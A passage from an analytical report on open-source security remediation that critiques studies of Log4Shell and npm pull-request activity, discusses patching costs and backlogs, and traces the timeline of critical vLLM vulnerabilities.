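The result depends on how weekends are counted. The period before disclosure had seven weekdays and two weekend days, and the period afterwards had 12 weekdays and six weekend days. Counting all days equally assumes that developers are as busy at weekends as on weekdays, while counting only weekdays assumes that they do no work at weekends. *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017), a study of Mozilla's developers, found that a weekend day had 24% as many comments as a weekday in the Firefox project and 12.2% as many in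 Firefox OS. The middle row of the table uses the Firefox figure.

| How the days count | Before: all work | After: all work | After: unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every calendar day equally | 55.6 | 52.7 | 43.4 |
| A weekend day as 24% of a weekday | 66.8 | 70.5 | 58.2 |
| Weekdays only | 71.4 | 79.0 | 65.2 |

Pull requests unrelated to Log4Shell fell on all three counts, by 22%, 13% and 9%. Total pull requests fell by 5% on the first count but rose by 6% and 11% on the other two. Log4Shell fixes therefore accounted for both increases.

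The fall in unrelated work is also uncertain, because the later period included Christmas. *When the Open Source Community Meets COVID-19* (2020) recorded a slight dip in GitHub contributions in late 2019 and early 2020, probably because of the holidays. If nobody in the sample opened an unrelated pull request from 24 to 27 December, the 782 in the later period would be spread over 14 days, or 55.9 a day, almost exactly the rate before disclosure. Counting only weekdays, the rate would be 78.2 a day, up from 71.4. This assumption overcorrects, since some people surely worked over Christmas, but it shows that the holidays could account for the whole decline.

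TechRepublic's *Log4j postmortem* cites a survey by (ISC)², an association of security professionals, in which 48% of cybersecurity teams gave up holidays and weekends to deal with Log4Shell, and 52% spent "weeks or more" on it. These were security teams and their extra hours went into the fix, so the survey does not show whether ordinary development continued at its usual pace over Christmas.

The daily rates also leave out 379 pull requests, because the lifespan analysis covers only 1,448 of the 1,827. The researchers do not explain the omission, but the missing pull requests had probably not closed. Of these, 326 concerned other work. If developers had opened all 326 after disclosure, the rate of pull requests for other work would have risen to 61.6 a day instead of falling to 43.4.

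Less extreme cases also matter. The rate per weekday would be the same in both periods if 234 of the 326 open pull requests dated from after disclosure. If the 326 were spread evenly across the month's weekdays, 206 would date from then. Recent pull requests are more likely to be still open, so the real number was probably higher than 206 and could well have reached 234. The rate per calendar day would be the same only if 290 dated from after disclosure, which is less likely. The totals are compatible with a modest fall in unrelated work, no change or a modest rise.

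### Why later pull requests can look faster

The missing pull requests matter even more for the lifespans. Statisticians call data censored when observation ends before some cases have finished. If a researcher ignores the unfinished cases, the sample loses slow cases, mostly from late in the period, because those had the least time to finish.

A project can appear to close pull requests faster, even if its pace hasn't changed, when a researcher leaves out those still open. Suppose a project opens two pull requests every day from 1 to 27 December, one of which always takes one day to close and the other 12. The researcher collects the data at the end of 27 December. All 18 pull requests from the first nine days have closed, after an average of 6.5 days. Of the 36 opened from 10 December onwards, only 23 have closed: 17 quick ones and the six slow ones opened from 10 to 15 December. Those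 23 took an average of 3.9 days, so the average closing time appears to have fallen by 40%.

The usual remedy is to keep each unfinished case in the calculation for as long as it was under observation. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) does this for flaws in the Linux kernel, using a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For pull requests, the estimated share still open after a time t is

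S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over each lifespan up to t at which any closed

where d is the number that closed at that age and n is the number that were open and under observation just before.

In the invented project, 34 of the later pull requests were observed for at least one day, and 17 of them closed at one day, so the share still open after that is 1 − 17 ÷ 34, or 50%. Six were observed for the full 12 days, and all six closed then, so the share drops to zero. The earlier pull requests give the same shares at both points, so the apparent speed-up disappears.

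It is hard to judge how much censoring contributed to the study's result. In the invented project, 24% of the pull requests were missing and Cliff's delta was 0.24, a small effect. In the study, 21% were missing and the effect was large, so censoring on this pattern would explain only part of it. But the real pull requests may have followed a different pattern. If all 379 missing ones came from after disclosure and outlasted every earlier one, a delta of 0.474 would shrink to about 0.05, a negligible effect. The truth is probably between these cases, but narrowing it down much would require the exact delta and the creation dates of the missing pull requests.

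The Log4Shell fixes have the same problem. The lifespan analysis leaves out 53 of the 219, almost a quarter. If these were still open, the median of half a day between opening and closing a pull request is too short.

Waiting before collecting the data also helps. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the Galaxy research software, collected its data on 9 May 2026 but kept only items from before the end of March, so every pull request had at least five weeks to reach an outcome. It treated pull requests that were still open as censored. It also separated merged pull requests from those closed without merging, a distinction the Log4Shell lifespans lack.

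### Bots and the search term

Automated accounts opened 431 of the 1,827 pull requests, or 23.59%. Maeprasart and colleagues do not report removing these from the lifespan comparison, and at least 52 must have stayed in, because the comparison covers 1,448 pull requests and people opened only 1,396.

Bots can change both the number of pull requests and their lifespans even if developers do nothing differently. Each new version of Log4j, or of a library that included it, could trigger another round of automatic pull requests. Projects also tend to handle these updates quickly. In the sample Hasan and colleagues read, projects adopted updates from bots a median of 9 days after the fixed release, against 89 days for updates that developers opened. A rise in the share of bot pull requests after 10 December would therefore have shortened lifespans even if developers reviewed everything at their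 usual pace. Separate results for the 1,396 human pull requests would have shown whether the developers' own pull requests followed the same pattern.

Searching for "log4j" is an imperfect way to separate Log4Shell work from other work. Every project in the sample used Log4j, so the search could match an ordinary change to logging settings. This was probably rare, because none of the 500 pull requests from the nine days before disclosure counted as Log4Shell work, though the researchers may have searched only the later ones. Missed fixes may be more common. A project that used Log4j through another library could fix the flaw by upgrading that library, and the pull request might never mention Log4j, so the researchers would have counted it as unrelated. Some of the 782 "unrelated" pull requests after disclosure may therefore have been part of the response. If so, other work fell by more than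 the daily rates suggest.

### Comparisons with other periods and projects

The most serious weakness is that Maeprasart and colleagues had nothing to compare their projects with. Nine days are too few to establish what is normal for a project. December is also unusual because some teams rush to finish work before the holidays and others slow down early. The same projects in December 2020, or Java projects that did not use Log4j, would have provided a baseline. If pull requests in the projects without Log4j also closed faster after 10 December 2021, the flaw could not be the reason.

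Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, made a stronger comparison. He studied OpenSSL, an encryption library, before and after the disclosure of a flaw called Heartbleed in April 2014, and used 50 months of data on each side. His method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the jump between them:

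y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the activity in month t, c is the month of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The jump at the event is τ, the change in the trend's slope is β₂, and the variation the model does not explain is ε. Because the model includes the earlier trend, growth that had already begun would not look like a reaction to the event.

OpenSSL's commits rose by 122 a month after Heartbleed, from about 46 just before it, and its monthly contributors rose by about 14, from seven. This is good evidence that a project can become much busier after a critical flaw, but OpenSSL was the upstream project, and the flaw was in its own code. It also received money and new team members, which a downstream project that has to change one version number does not get. By the end of 2014, the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members,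 four of them funded to work full time.

The OpenSSL figures also show that a rise in total commits does not mean every kind of work increased. Commits rose while the amount of code fell. When a big clean-up began in February 2015, the project lost about 12,000 statements, almost 11% of its code, and it did not start growing again until 2016. Developers were deleting old features, reformatting files and fixing flaws.

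No later study appears to have repeated the Log4Shell comparison. Studies by Wen and Peng and by Tanaka and colleagues measured how long patches took, but not what else developers were doing. Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues did look at other work in npm projects and found 4,699 pull requests and issues that coincided with 554 security advisories. But a count of activity while flaws were open cannot show whether that activity was higher or lower than usual.

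Maeprasart and colleagues cite a replication package on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. A better test would start from their list of projects and extend the record into early 2022 to capture pull requests that were slow to close. It would also separate bots from people, compare each project's activity with its own a year earlier, and check whether pull requests open on 10 December closed before or after the project's first Log4j upgrade.

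## Whether other work delays the fix, and what stopping it costs

Even a clear rise in other work after Log4Shell would not show that this work delayed the fix, because developers may have done it while waiting for something else. To tell whether it caused a delay, researchers need to know what the people responsible for the fix were doing. The npm study by Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues comes closest to this, because they checked who handled the other work.

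### Other work in npm projects

The researchers started with 11,879 advisories that GitHub had collected between October 2017 and April 2023. They kept 554 about npm packages and matched them to 348 repositories. They then selected 2,159 pull requests and 2,547 issues that closed while a flaw was open, from more than 1.2 million pull requests and issues in those repositories.

That is eight or nine per advisory, which is few for projects that averaged about 3,500 pull requests and issues over their histories. A project that took eight years to accumulate that many would have handled eight or nine a week, so the periods were probably short. The paper says that a period runs from when the vulnerability "is first created" to when it closes. "First created" is ambiguous, but the periods may have started only when someone opened the issue or pull request for the flaw. If so, the study leaves out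 any delay before that point, which is when most of the delay in Java projects occurred.

A keyword search classified 33.5% of the other work as features and 30.97% as bug fixes, but the feature keywords included "bump", "upgrade" and "dependencies", so routine library updates counted as features. Three of the researchers also read a sample of 326 pull requests and 334 issues. Only 2.2% concerned the flaw, and 67.8% concerned neither the flaw nor any dependency update. The remaining 30% were presumably updates to other dependencies, which a team might reasonably want to continue during a security problem.

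The maintainer who fixed the flaw also handled 37.99% of the pull requests and 20.18% of the issues. The researchers measured this by comparing the account that merged each pull request or closed each issue with the account that did so for the flaw. Merging may take only a few seconds once someone else has written and reviewed the code, so these shares don't show how much of the maintainer's time went to other work. In a project with only one maintainer, both shares would always be 100%. Other people handled about 62% of the pull requests, and telling them to stop would have sped up the fix only if they could have helped with it.

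### What the 45.89% measures

Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues report that maintainers used 45.89% of the mitigation period, on average, to work on these other contributions. The method calculates this share from dates, not hours worked. Suppose a flaw stays open for ten days, and a maintainer merges an unrelated pull request at the end of the fourth. The method counts the first four days, or 40% of the period, as taken up by that pull request, whether the maintainer spent all four days on it or five minutes.

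The average would also be near 50% if the other work had nothing to do with the fix. Pull requests and issues that closed at random moments while a flaw was open would, on average, close halfway through that period. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 50% to 60%, possibly because 45.89% is the share of the period left after the other work closed. The share before it closed would then be 54.11%, which falls in that range. Both figures are close to half, so the discrepancy makes little practical difference.

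The researchers wanted to know whether developers cleared other work early in the period or did it alongside the fix. An average near the middle of the period fits the second pattern better. But the researchers counted only work that closed before the fix, so they could not have found work that developers put off until afterwards. In their conclusion, they still repeat, almost word for word, the Log4Shell study's claim that developers resolved all their pending work first. They also repeat that study's argument for helping developers do so, although they earlier tell practitioners to fix flaws as fast as possible.

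The study cannot show that other work delayed fixes. If a project closes one pull request a day, a flaw that stays open for 100 days will coincide with 100 of them, compared with ten for a flaw open for ten days. The slowest fixes would therefore coincide with the most other work even if that work delayed none of them. The researchers also acknowledge that counts of pull requests and issues may not reflect developers' workload. A better test would compare fixes by the same maintainer in busy and quiet weeks, and count only work already waiting when the flaw arrived.

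Some evidence links frequent releases with up-to-date dependencies. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that the median dependency was 172 days behind its latest major version in services deployed every day, against 295 days in services deployed less than once a month. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its comparison does not show that deploying often keeps dependencies up to date, since teams that do both may have better tests or more staff. Still, if ordinary work usually crowded out updates, one might expect the services deployed most often to have the most outdated dependencies, but theirs were more current than those in the services deployed least often.

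### Which steps extra people can shorten

Stopping other work speeds up only the steps that are waiting for people. If a step takes up a share p of the total response time, and extra people make it s times as fast, the total falls by

saving = p × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

However many people join in, the saving cannot exceed p.

The Log4Shell medians from Maeprasart and colleagues suggest that halving the half-day of review would shorten the 5.97 days from disclosure to closing by roughly 4%, compared with roughly 41% for halving the 4.88 days before anyone opened a pull request.

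| Step that takes half as long | Saving, from the medians | Saving, from the means |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to closing of the pull request | 4% | 10% |
| Disclosure to opening of the pull request | 41% | 42% |

These figures are only illustrations, because the medians of two stages do not necessarily add up to the median of the total. Suppose three projects wait 1, 4 and 9 days before opening a pull request, and then take 6, 1 and 0 days to review it. The median wait is four days and the median review is one, which add up to five, but the totals are 7, 5 and 9 days, with a median of seven. Still, the means show a similar pattern, and only a very large error would make review the slow step.

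So a manager who pulls developers off other projects to review the upgrade will gain very little. Having those developers start the upgrade sooner could help much more, depending on why it had not started. The team may not have heard of the flaw, or may not have known that its software used Log4j. Stopping work on a feature would clearly help only if the team knew both and was busy with that feature. The 4.88 days cover all of these cases, and no one has published a breakdown.

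Some of the wait was also for Apache, whose first three fixed versions came out 0, 3 and 8 days after disclosure. A project that opened a pull request one day after each release would have done so 1, 4 and 9 days after disclosure, a median of four days. If its developers had stopped all other work and opened each pull request on the day of the release, they would have removed all the delay they controlled, but the median would have fallen by only a quarter, to three days.

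Delays after the merge often have causes other than a lack of staff, such as the need to wait for a vendor's update or a safe time to install it. Marcin Kurc, the head of a software reliability company, told TechRepublic that many engineering teams panicked because they could not predict how the fix would affect users. Log4Shell came during the busiest weeks of the year for online shops, when an outage would have been especially expensive.

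Testing can be slow too. Sergei Egorov, whose company makes testing tools, said in the same article that old code often has no tests, and that the developers who understood it may have left. Java links a program to its libraries when the program runs, so a team cannot be fully confident in an upgrade until it runs the program with the new version.

If deployment takes another 30 days after the merge, the 2.44 days saved by halving the initial wait are less than 7% of the whole remediation window. Saving them may still be worthwhile, because attackers were most active soon after disclosure and an early day of exposure can be more dangerous than a late one. But a team that measures only its pull requests could easily assign its extra people to the wrong stage of remediation.

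AI is making patches cheaper to draft, so more of the delay now comes after drafting, when engineers have to check the patch, schedule a release and confirm that users have installed it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that human and organisational capacity still limits this work. It describes the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven autonomous systems searched more than 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones, at an average of about $152 per completed task. Only 11 of the 18 real flaws received patches. For Log4j, the typical fix changed a single line, so writing it was never the main difficulty.

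### What the Log4Shell response cost

The best-known labor figure comes from a US cabinet department, which spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, or roughly 18 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board obtained the figure from the federal chief information security officer. In its report, the board does not name the department or state how many systems the staff had to check, so nobody can tell whether 33,000 hours was efficient.

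The Board found that organisations often bore these burdens for weeks or months, and that other work and other security fixes suffered. Disconnecting vulnerable systems interrupted the work those systems supported. The Board also reported burnout among security staff and worried that it would drive people out of the profession.

It is hard to say what this effort prevented. When the Board finished its review, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. The rapid response may be the reason, or the experts may have overestimated the danger. The Board could not tell which, because many organisations kept no record of attempts to exploit the flaw and reporting was mostly voluntary. Its review also lasted only 90 days and did not reach some sectors, including makers of medical devices.

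The (ISC)² survey of security staff gives a wider, though less reliable, view of the cost. The association, which now writes its name as ISC2, polled 269 professionals online in February 2022. ISC2's *The severity of the Log4j crisis highlights the real-world consequences* (2022) reports these answers:

| Effect of the Log4j response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The team spent weeks or more than a month on it | 52% |
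| The team gave up holidays and weekends | 48% |
| The organisation was less secure in the meantime | 27% |
| The team had fallen behind on its 2022 security priorities | 23% |

ISC2 warns that the sample is not statistically representative. People who had a difficult December may have been more likely to answer, and ISC2 used the results to argue that employers should hire and train more security staff. The wording is also ambiguous. Respondents said how long their team "collectively" spent, so a team of ten that worked on Log4j for four days could truthfully have answered eight weeks.

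Even with these limits, the 27% is important because it represents about 73 people who thought their organisation had become less secure while fixing a security flaw. In ISC2's *LOG4J REMEDIATION EXPOSES* (2022), one respondent described having to reassess the situation almost every week as new Log4j flaws appeared. Another asked for more staff so that teams could handle the next disclosure without burning people out or neglecting day-to-day security work.

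Most of this evidence concerns security and IT staff, but the advice to stop other work is usually meant for feature developers. The harm from delaying a new feature is fairly predictable. When a company moves its security team onto one flaw, the team leaves other work undone, including watching for intruders and fixing other flaws, and the harm may not appear until an attacker finds one of those flaws. An instruction to drop everything should therefore exempt other urgent security work.

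### How many flaws organisations can fix

Most organisations already have more known flaws than they can deal with. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* covers 1.6 million applications and 141.3 million findings from the company's scanning tools. It estimates that the median organisation fixes around 10% of its flaws each month, while top performers fix 16.2%, down from 16.5% a year earlier. The share of organisations with flaws open for more than a year rose from 74% to 82%.

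Veracode also charts capacity by application. The chart's labels appear to mark tenths of the distribution, which would put the median application at only 4.4% a month. This can be consistent with the median for organisations, since an organisation may work hard on a few important applications and leave the rest almost untouched.

If an organisation fixed a constant share r of its open flaws each month, the share still open after m months would be

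share open = (1 − r)^m

If organisations fixed 10% of their remaining flaws each month, half would be fixed after 6.6 months, or about 200 days. Veracode measured a half-life of 243 days for all flaws and 358 days for those in third-party code. It attributes part of the difference to indirect dependencies, because upgrading a library can break the package that uses it. At a constant rate with a half-life of 243 days, about 12% of flaws would still be open after two years. The actual figure was about 28%, so organisations fix some flaws quickly and leave others for years. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast a team can fix a flaw it prioritises.

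The 10% figure matches an earlier finding by Cyentia Institute, the research firm that also analysed Veracode's data. Its *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* found that a typical organisation could fix about one in ten of its flaws, whatever its size. Larger organisations have more people but also more software. Cyentia's summary of the Veracode results, *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), describes the current pace of fixing as too slow to stop backlogs from growing.

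An emergency makes a backlog worse, and the effect can last a long time. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws, finds 100 new ones each month and fixes 10% of what is open, so its backlog stays level. If an emergency takes half of its fixing capacity for one month, it fixes 50 flaws instead of 100 and ends the month with 1,050. If it then returns to fixing 10% a month, it will still have about 24 extra flaws seven months later. If it can never fix more than 100 a month, it will keep all 50 extra flaws indefinitely. If emergencies halved the 10% rate every month, the backlog would climb towards 2,000.

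Veracode advises organisations with many old flaws to reserve 10% to 15% of their development capacity for fixing them with AI-generated patches that people review. The company sells a tool for this, but reserving the time makes sense even without it. Doing so slows feature work a little all year and leaves the team with a smaller backlog when the next critical flaw appears.

Organisations have also become slower to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of these flaws in all kinds of software, and added Log4Shell on 10 December 2021. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) puts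 the sample at 13,000 organisations and adds that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. If each took 43 days to fix completely, roughly two would be open at any time. An organisation that stopped all other work until each flaw was fixed would rarely get back to it.

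Qualys, a security company that supplied records for Verizon's analysis, counts instances, meaning each copy of a flaw on each machine. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure is higher, at 43 days, probably because an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has dealt with the last copy. It may update most of its machines in the first two weeks and then spend a month on a few that are hard to find or risky to restart.

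Abbasi, who works for Qualys, concludes that no extra investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, told an audience that patching faster was now impossible, and compared the limit to the speed of light. The Qualys figures do not quite support these claims. The number of instances grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. If organisations closed 73% of the first group and 65% of the second within 28 days, the number they closed in that time rose by almost 60%, from about 216 million to about 343 million, though this was not enough to keep up. Instances are also a poor measure of human effort, since an automatic update can fix thousands of copies, while a single awkward server can take an engineer a week.

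Verizon's more practical advice is to choose carefully what to fix first. Its full report, as quoted by IT Brew, estimates that organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of instances in the first week.

### What the best responders had in common

The organisations that the Cyber Safety Review Board considered most effective had worked out much of this order before December 2021. They knew where they used Log4j and which systems were critical to their work, and they had decided how to keep managers and customers informed. When Log4Shell appeared, they brought together people who normally worked apart, such as the security team, the IT staff and the testers who try to break into the organisation's systems. Some also set up a group to coordinate the work and question suppliers.

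This preparation mainly shortens the wait before the first pull request, where a team can save the most time. Security teams that could block suspicious traffic gained some time to test the upgrade, although the Board stressed that such measures did not correct the underlying flaw.

People disagree about how thoroughly to track software components. One respondent to the ISC2 poll compared modern software to a model made of LEGO bricks and complained that developers had been very lax about tracking which bricks they used. Another thought that tracking every embedded component was unrealistic, and preferred to watch for disclosures, keep detailed logs and have more people ready to work extra hours. The Board partly agreed with the second view. It recommended accurate inventories, but also heard that cataloguing every component could take a prohibitive amount of labour and that the tools to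 do it automatically did not yet exist.

Preparation competes with emergencies for staff, but some teams used the Log4j crisis to prepare for the next one. One ISC2 respondent said that Log4j had exposed many gaps in their organisation's technology and processes, and that the team was using the event to fix them.

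## How quickly flaws in open-source AI software are patched and exploited

Log4Shell and the npm study concern Java and JavaScript, but most AI software is written in Python and uses different libraries. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models. It found that most of the projects that listed their dependencies allowed a version with a known flaw, and that few had merged a pull request to fix one. The public record of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, shows one critical flaw in more detail, along with the other work going on at the time.

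### Vulnerable versions in language-model repositories

The researchers took most of their models from a review of 395 papers, found each model's code on GitHub, and added seven well-known models through web searches. They then collected 890 known flaws in the packages the code used.

Thirty-three of the repositories had a file listing the project's dependencies and which versions of them it accepts. In 25 of these (75.8%), at least one entry allowed a vulnerable version. The most affected package was transformers, a library for loading and running models. Of its 22 entries, 18 allowed a vulnerable version.

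Liu and colleagues counted an entry that accepts a range of versions as vulnerable if any version in the range had a flaw. That was true of 28.5% of ranges, while 19.8% of exact versions had a flaw. This method overstates the danger of ranges, because a project that accepts a flawed version "or anything newer" counts as vulnerable even though a new user would normally get the newest release. A flawed exact version is more worrying, because every new user gets it until a maintainer edits the file. The researchers also did not check whether projects used the flawed part of a library.

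The 75.8% also depends on the length of the lists. If each of n entries independently had a chance q of being vulnerable, the share of files with at least one vulnerable entry would be

share = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The average file had about 12 entries. If vulnerable entries were spread randomly across files of that length, only 11% of entries would need to be vulnerable for three quarters of files to contain at least one. The actual rate was 23.2%, so the vulnerable entries must have been concentrated in some of the repositories.

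To see how maintainers responded to flaws, the team searched the 52 repositories for words such as "security" and "CVE" and read the 914 merged pull requests that matched. Only 100 dealt with a real flaw, 79 of them by upgrading a dependency. All 100 came from just nine repositories. Among those nine, repositories with more GitHub stars tended to have more of these pull requests (a correlation of 0.966), so a few popular projects probably supplied most of them.

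Some of the other 43 repositories may still have received a fix. A routine upgrade can include one without mentioning it, as most did in the Java projects that Hasan and colleagues studied, and a keyword search would miss it.

These are mostly research repositories, not the code that labs run for customers. Researchers often publish such code alongside a paper and then leave it unchanged, partly so others can reproduce the results.

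### Eleven days and six days

The median dependency upgrade in the study came 11 days after the library published a fixed version. Few upgrades came after 100 days, but the slowest took 502. For Log4Shell, the median was about six days, counted from disclosure. The two figures aren't comparable because libraries usually don't publish their fixes on the day of disclosure.

Of the flaws that Liu and colleagues collected, libraries fixed 68.9% before disclosure and 28% afterwards, and never fixed the other 3.1%. Fixes made after disclosure took a median of 25 days, or 15 for critical flaws. The table shows two hypothetical projects that both merge an upgrade 11 days after the release of the fixed version.

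| | Library fixes the flaw first | Disclosure comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release | 20 days before disclosure | 25 days after disclosure |
| Project merges the upgrade | 9 days before disclosure | 36 days after disclosure |
| Release to merge, as for the language models | 11 days | 11 days |
| Disclosure to merge, as for Log4Shell | Already patched | 36 days |

A usable fix for Log4Shell was released about a day after disclosure, so the time to a project's first upgrade is nearly the same whether it is measured from the disclosure or from the release. For AI libraries, that choice can make the same project look prompt or a month late.

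Both medians leave out projects that never upgraded. In the figures for libraries, TensorFlow (a framework for building and training models), Django (for websites) and Ansible (for managing servers) account for 632 of the 890 flaws, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 of them. The 25-day figure may therefore be a poor guide to newer software such as inference engines.

### A critical vLLM flaw, step by step

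vLLM runs around the clock on more than 500,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to the core maintainer Smith, in *Project Update*. On 2 February 2026 the project disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which could let a stranger run code on a vLLM server without logging in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical, with a score of 9.8. Red Hat sells products built on vLLM.

The attack combined two flaws. vLLM's error messages could reveal where data sat in the server's memory, which weakened a standard defence. The attacker also needed a flaw, already assigned its own CVE number, in a component that decodes images and video. The case therefore partly involves a dependency, although vLLM's developers could block the attack by removing the memory information from their own error messages. GitLab, a code-hosting company that republishes advisories, notes that servers not running a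 video model were unaffected.

The vLLM project fixed the error messages in two pull requests. Lutra Security's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) gives the date GitHub reserved the CVE number. *vLLM 开发动态报告* (2026), an automated Chinese-language daily log of the project's GitHub activity, records the second pull request.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 January | A developer opens the first fix |
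| 9 January | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 14 January | The project merges the second fix |
| About 20 January | Version 0.14.0 comes out, still vulnerable |
| 24 to 31 January | Version 0.14.1 comes out with the fix |
| 2 February | The project discloses the flaw |

Two of these dates are ranges. The first fix was opened between 7 and 10 January, since GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in order and the fix's number falls between those from the two dates. Version 0.14.1 was released between 24 January, when a documentation change was waiting for it, and 30 January, when the log shows a user running it.

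The second fix was open for two hours and 14 minutes, then took at least ten days to reach users in a release. Version 0.14.0 came out during that time without the fix, probably because the developers had settled that version's contents before 14 January. An earlier patch release could have shortened the wait much more than extra reviewers could.

The fix was public for 19 days before disclosure, about twice as long as Log4j's. The fix's title described it as standardising error responses and did not mention security. A neutral title makes a fix harder for attackers to notice, but gives downstream teams no reason to hurry. Teams that installed 0.14.1 immediately were safe before they knew about the flaw, and the rest had to start patching when it was disclosed on 2 February.

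A later vLLM flaw, which could let a malicious model run code on servers that used a particular Python setting, was also fixed before it was published. The fix came out in version 0.22.0, and NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, published the flaw 24 days later, on 22 June 2026. *pypi vllm 0.22.0* lists 459 commits from 230 contributors in that release. A team that wanted the fix from an official release had to install that version or a later one, which gave it more to test than a one-line change to Log4j.

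Upgrading vLLM can also break things. After 0.14.0, users reported a memory leak and models that failed to load. By 2 February the developers were preparing version 0.15.1 to fix bugs introduced in 0.15.0. Version 0.15.1 also upgraded two vulnerable dependencies, aiohttp and Protobuf, according to FList, a website that copies release notes. A team that had moved to 0.15.0 to fix the critical flaw therefore needed another upgrade within days, much as Log4j's users did in December 2021.

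Companies and institutions that distribute vLLM responded at different speeds. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, issued its own advisory, *CGA-86m7-jvmf-2w7h* (2026), on 6 February. The Ohio Supercomputer Center told researchers to switch to 0.14.1 or later in *vLLM versions prior to 0.14.1 are deprecated*. NVD lists fixed packages for several Red Hat products, with version numbers that appear to be timestamps. If so, Red Hat built the packages for version 3.2 of its AI Inference Server on 27 February and those for version 3.3 on 25 June. NVD added three more Red Hat notices on 29 June, 147 days after disclosure. A vendor can fix one product months after it fixes another, so a company that gets vLLM through a vendor may wait much longer for a patch than vLLM's own dates suggest.

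### What else vLLM merged

vLLM's developers kept merging other work after the second fix. They merged 341 other pull requests on the 14 days for which the daily log has counts, out of the 19 from 14 January to 1 February. The five missing days were all weekdays, and at the usual weekday rate the total for all 19 days would be about 490.

The table gives daily averages over the days that have counts. Each day in the log runs from about 11:00 to 11:00 China time, which is close to a calendar day in the Americas.

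| Period | Days counted | Merged per day | Opened per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays before the second fix | 5, 6, 7 and 13 January | 38.3 | 60.0 |
| Weekdays from the fix to disclosure | 14, 15, 16, 20, 21, 26, 28 and 30 January | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| Weekdays after disclosure | 9, 12 and 13 February | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Weekend days from the fix to disclosure | 17, 18, 24, 25 and 31 January, 1 February | 18.8 | 26.0 |
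| Weekend days after disclosure | 7 and 8 February | 15.5 | 30.0 |

The table leaves out 2 February, when the project merged 30 pull requests and opened 78, because most of that day, as the log counts it, had passed before NVD published the flaw. The merge rates of 30.1 a day on weekdays and 18.8 a day at weekends come to about 806 merges in 30 days, which fits Smith's figure of more than 800 pull requests a month.

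The pace of work on weekdays barely changed after disclosure, but vLLM's developers had already released the fix by then, so they had little reason to stop. A better test is the period between 9 January, when somebody had already reported the flaw, and 14 January, when the project merged the second fix. The log covers only two full days in that period. The project merged 22 pull requests on Saturday 10 January, and merged 33 and opened 60 on Tuesday 13 January. On the first three weekdays in the table, it merged an average of 40 and opened an average of 60. The project clearly did not stop other work. It may have merged slightly less, but 33 is within the range of 20 to 42 weekday merges over the next few weeks.

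The log for 14 January also shows that the author of the second fix worked on other tasks that day. About an hour before opening the fix, the author opened a pull request to reorganise code for images and other media. The author opened another pull request about an hour after the project merged the fix, and the project merged both of these the same day. The other tasks could have delayed the fix by a few hours at most.

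This is the closest available test of parallel activity in AI software. It improves on the Log4Shell comparison by including a baseline and the days on which the fix took place, but it covers only one flaw in one project. vLLM has more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 companies, and no manager could order them all to stop. Most probably did not know about the flaw before 2 February. The log also doesn't record how long labs that run vLLM took to install the fix.

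### When a fix leaves part of the flaw

Ongoing development left the fix for CVE-2026-22778 incomplete, which the timing of the fix does not show. The fix added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages, and applied it at four places in one part of vLLM. Aizen reports in *incomplete CVE-2026-22778 fix leaks PIL repr addresses via the Anthropic API router* that code added at the time of the fix or later sent error messages to users without passing them through that function. This code is in the part of vLLM that supports programs written for Anthropic's interface. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists the problem on 17 June, 154 days after the project merged the second fix.

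Aizen rates the remaining leak 5.3, a medium score, because it reveals a memory address but does not let an attacker run code by itself. Still, the leak shows that other development work can weaken a fix even when it doesn't delay it. A developer who adds a feature the following week may not know that error messages now need cleaning, particularly if the fix looked like routine tidying. An automated test that fails whenever an error message contains a memory address might have prevented this, but pausing all other work for a day would not have.

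CVE-2026-4944 is a similar failure in a different part of vLLM. Some models come with their own code, and vLLM has a setting that lets users refuse to run it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM's files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, allowed that code to run even when the user had refused. An attacker could therefore publish a malicious model and run code on the servers of anyone who loaded it. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

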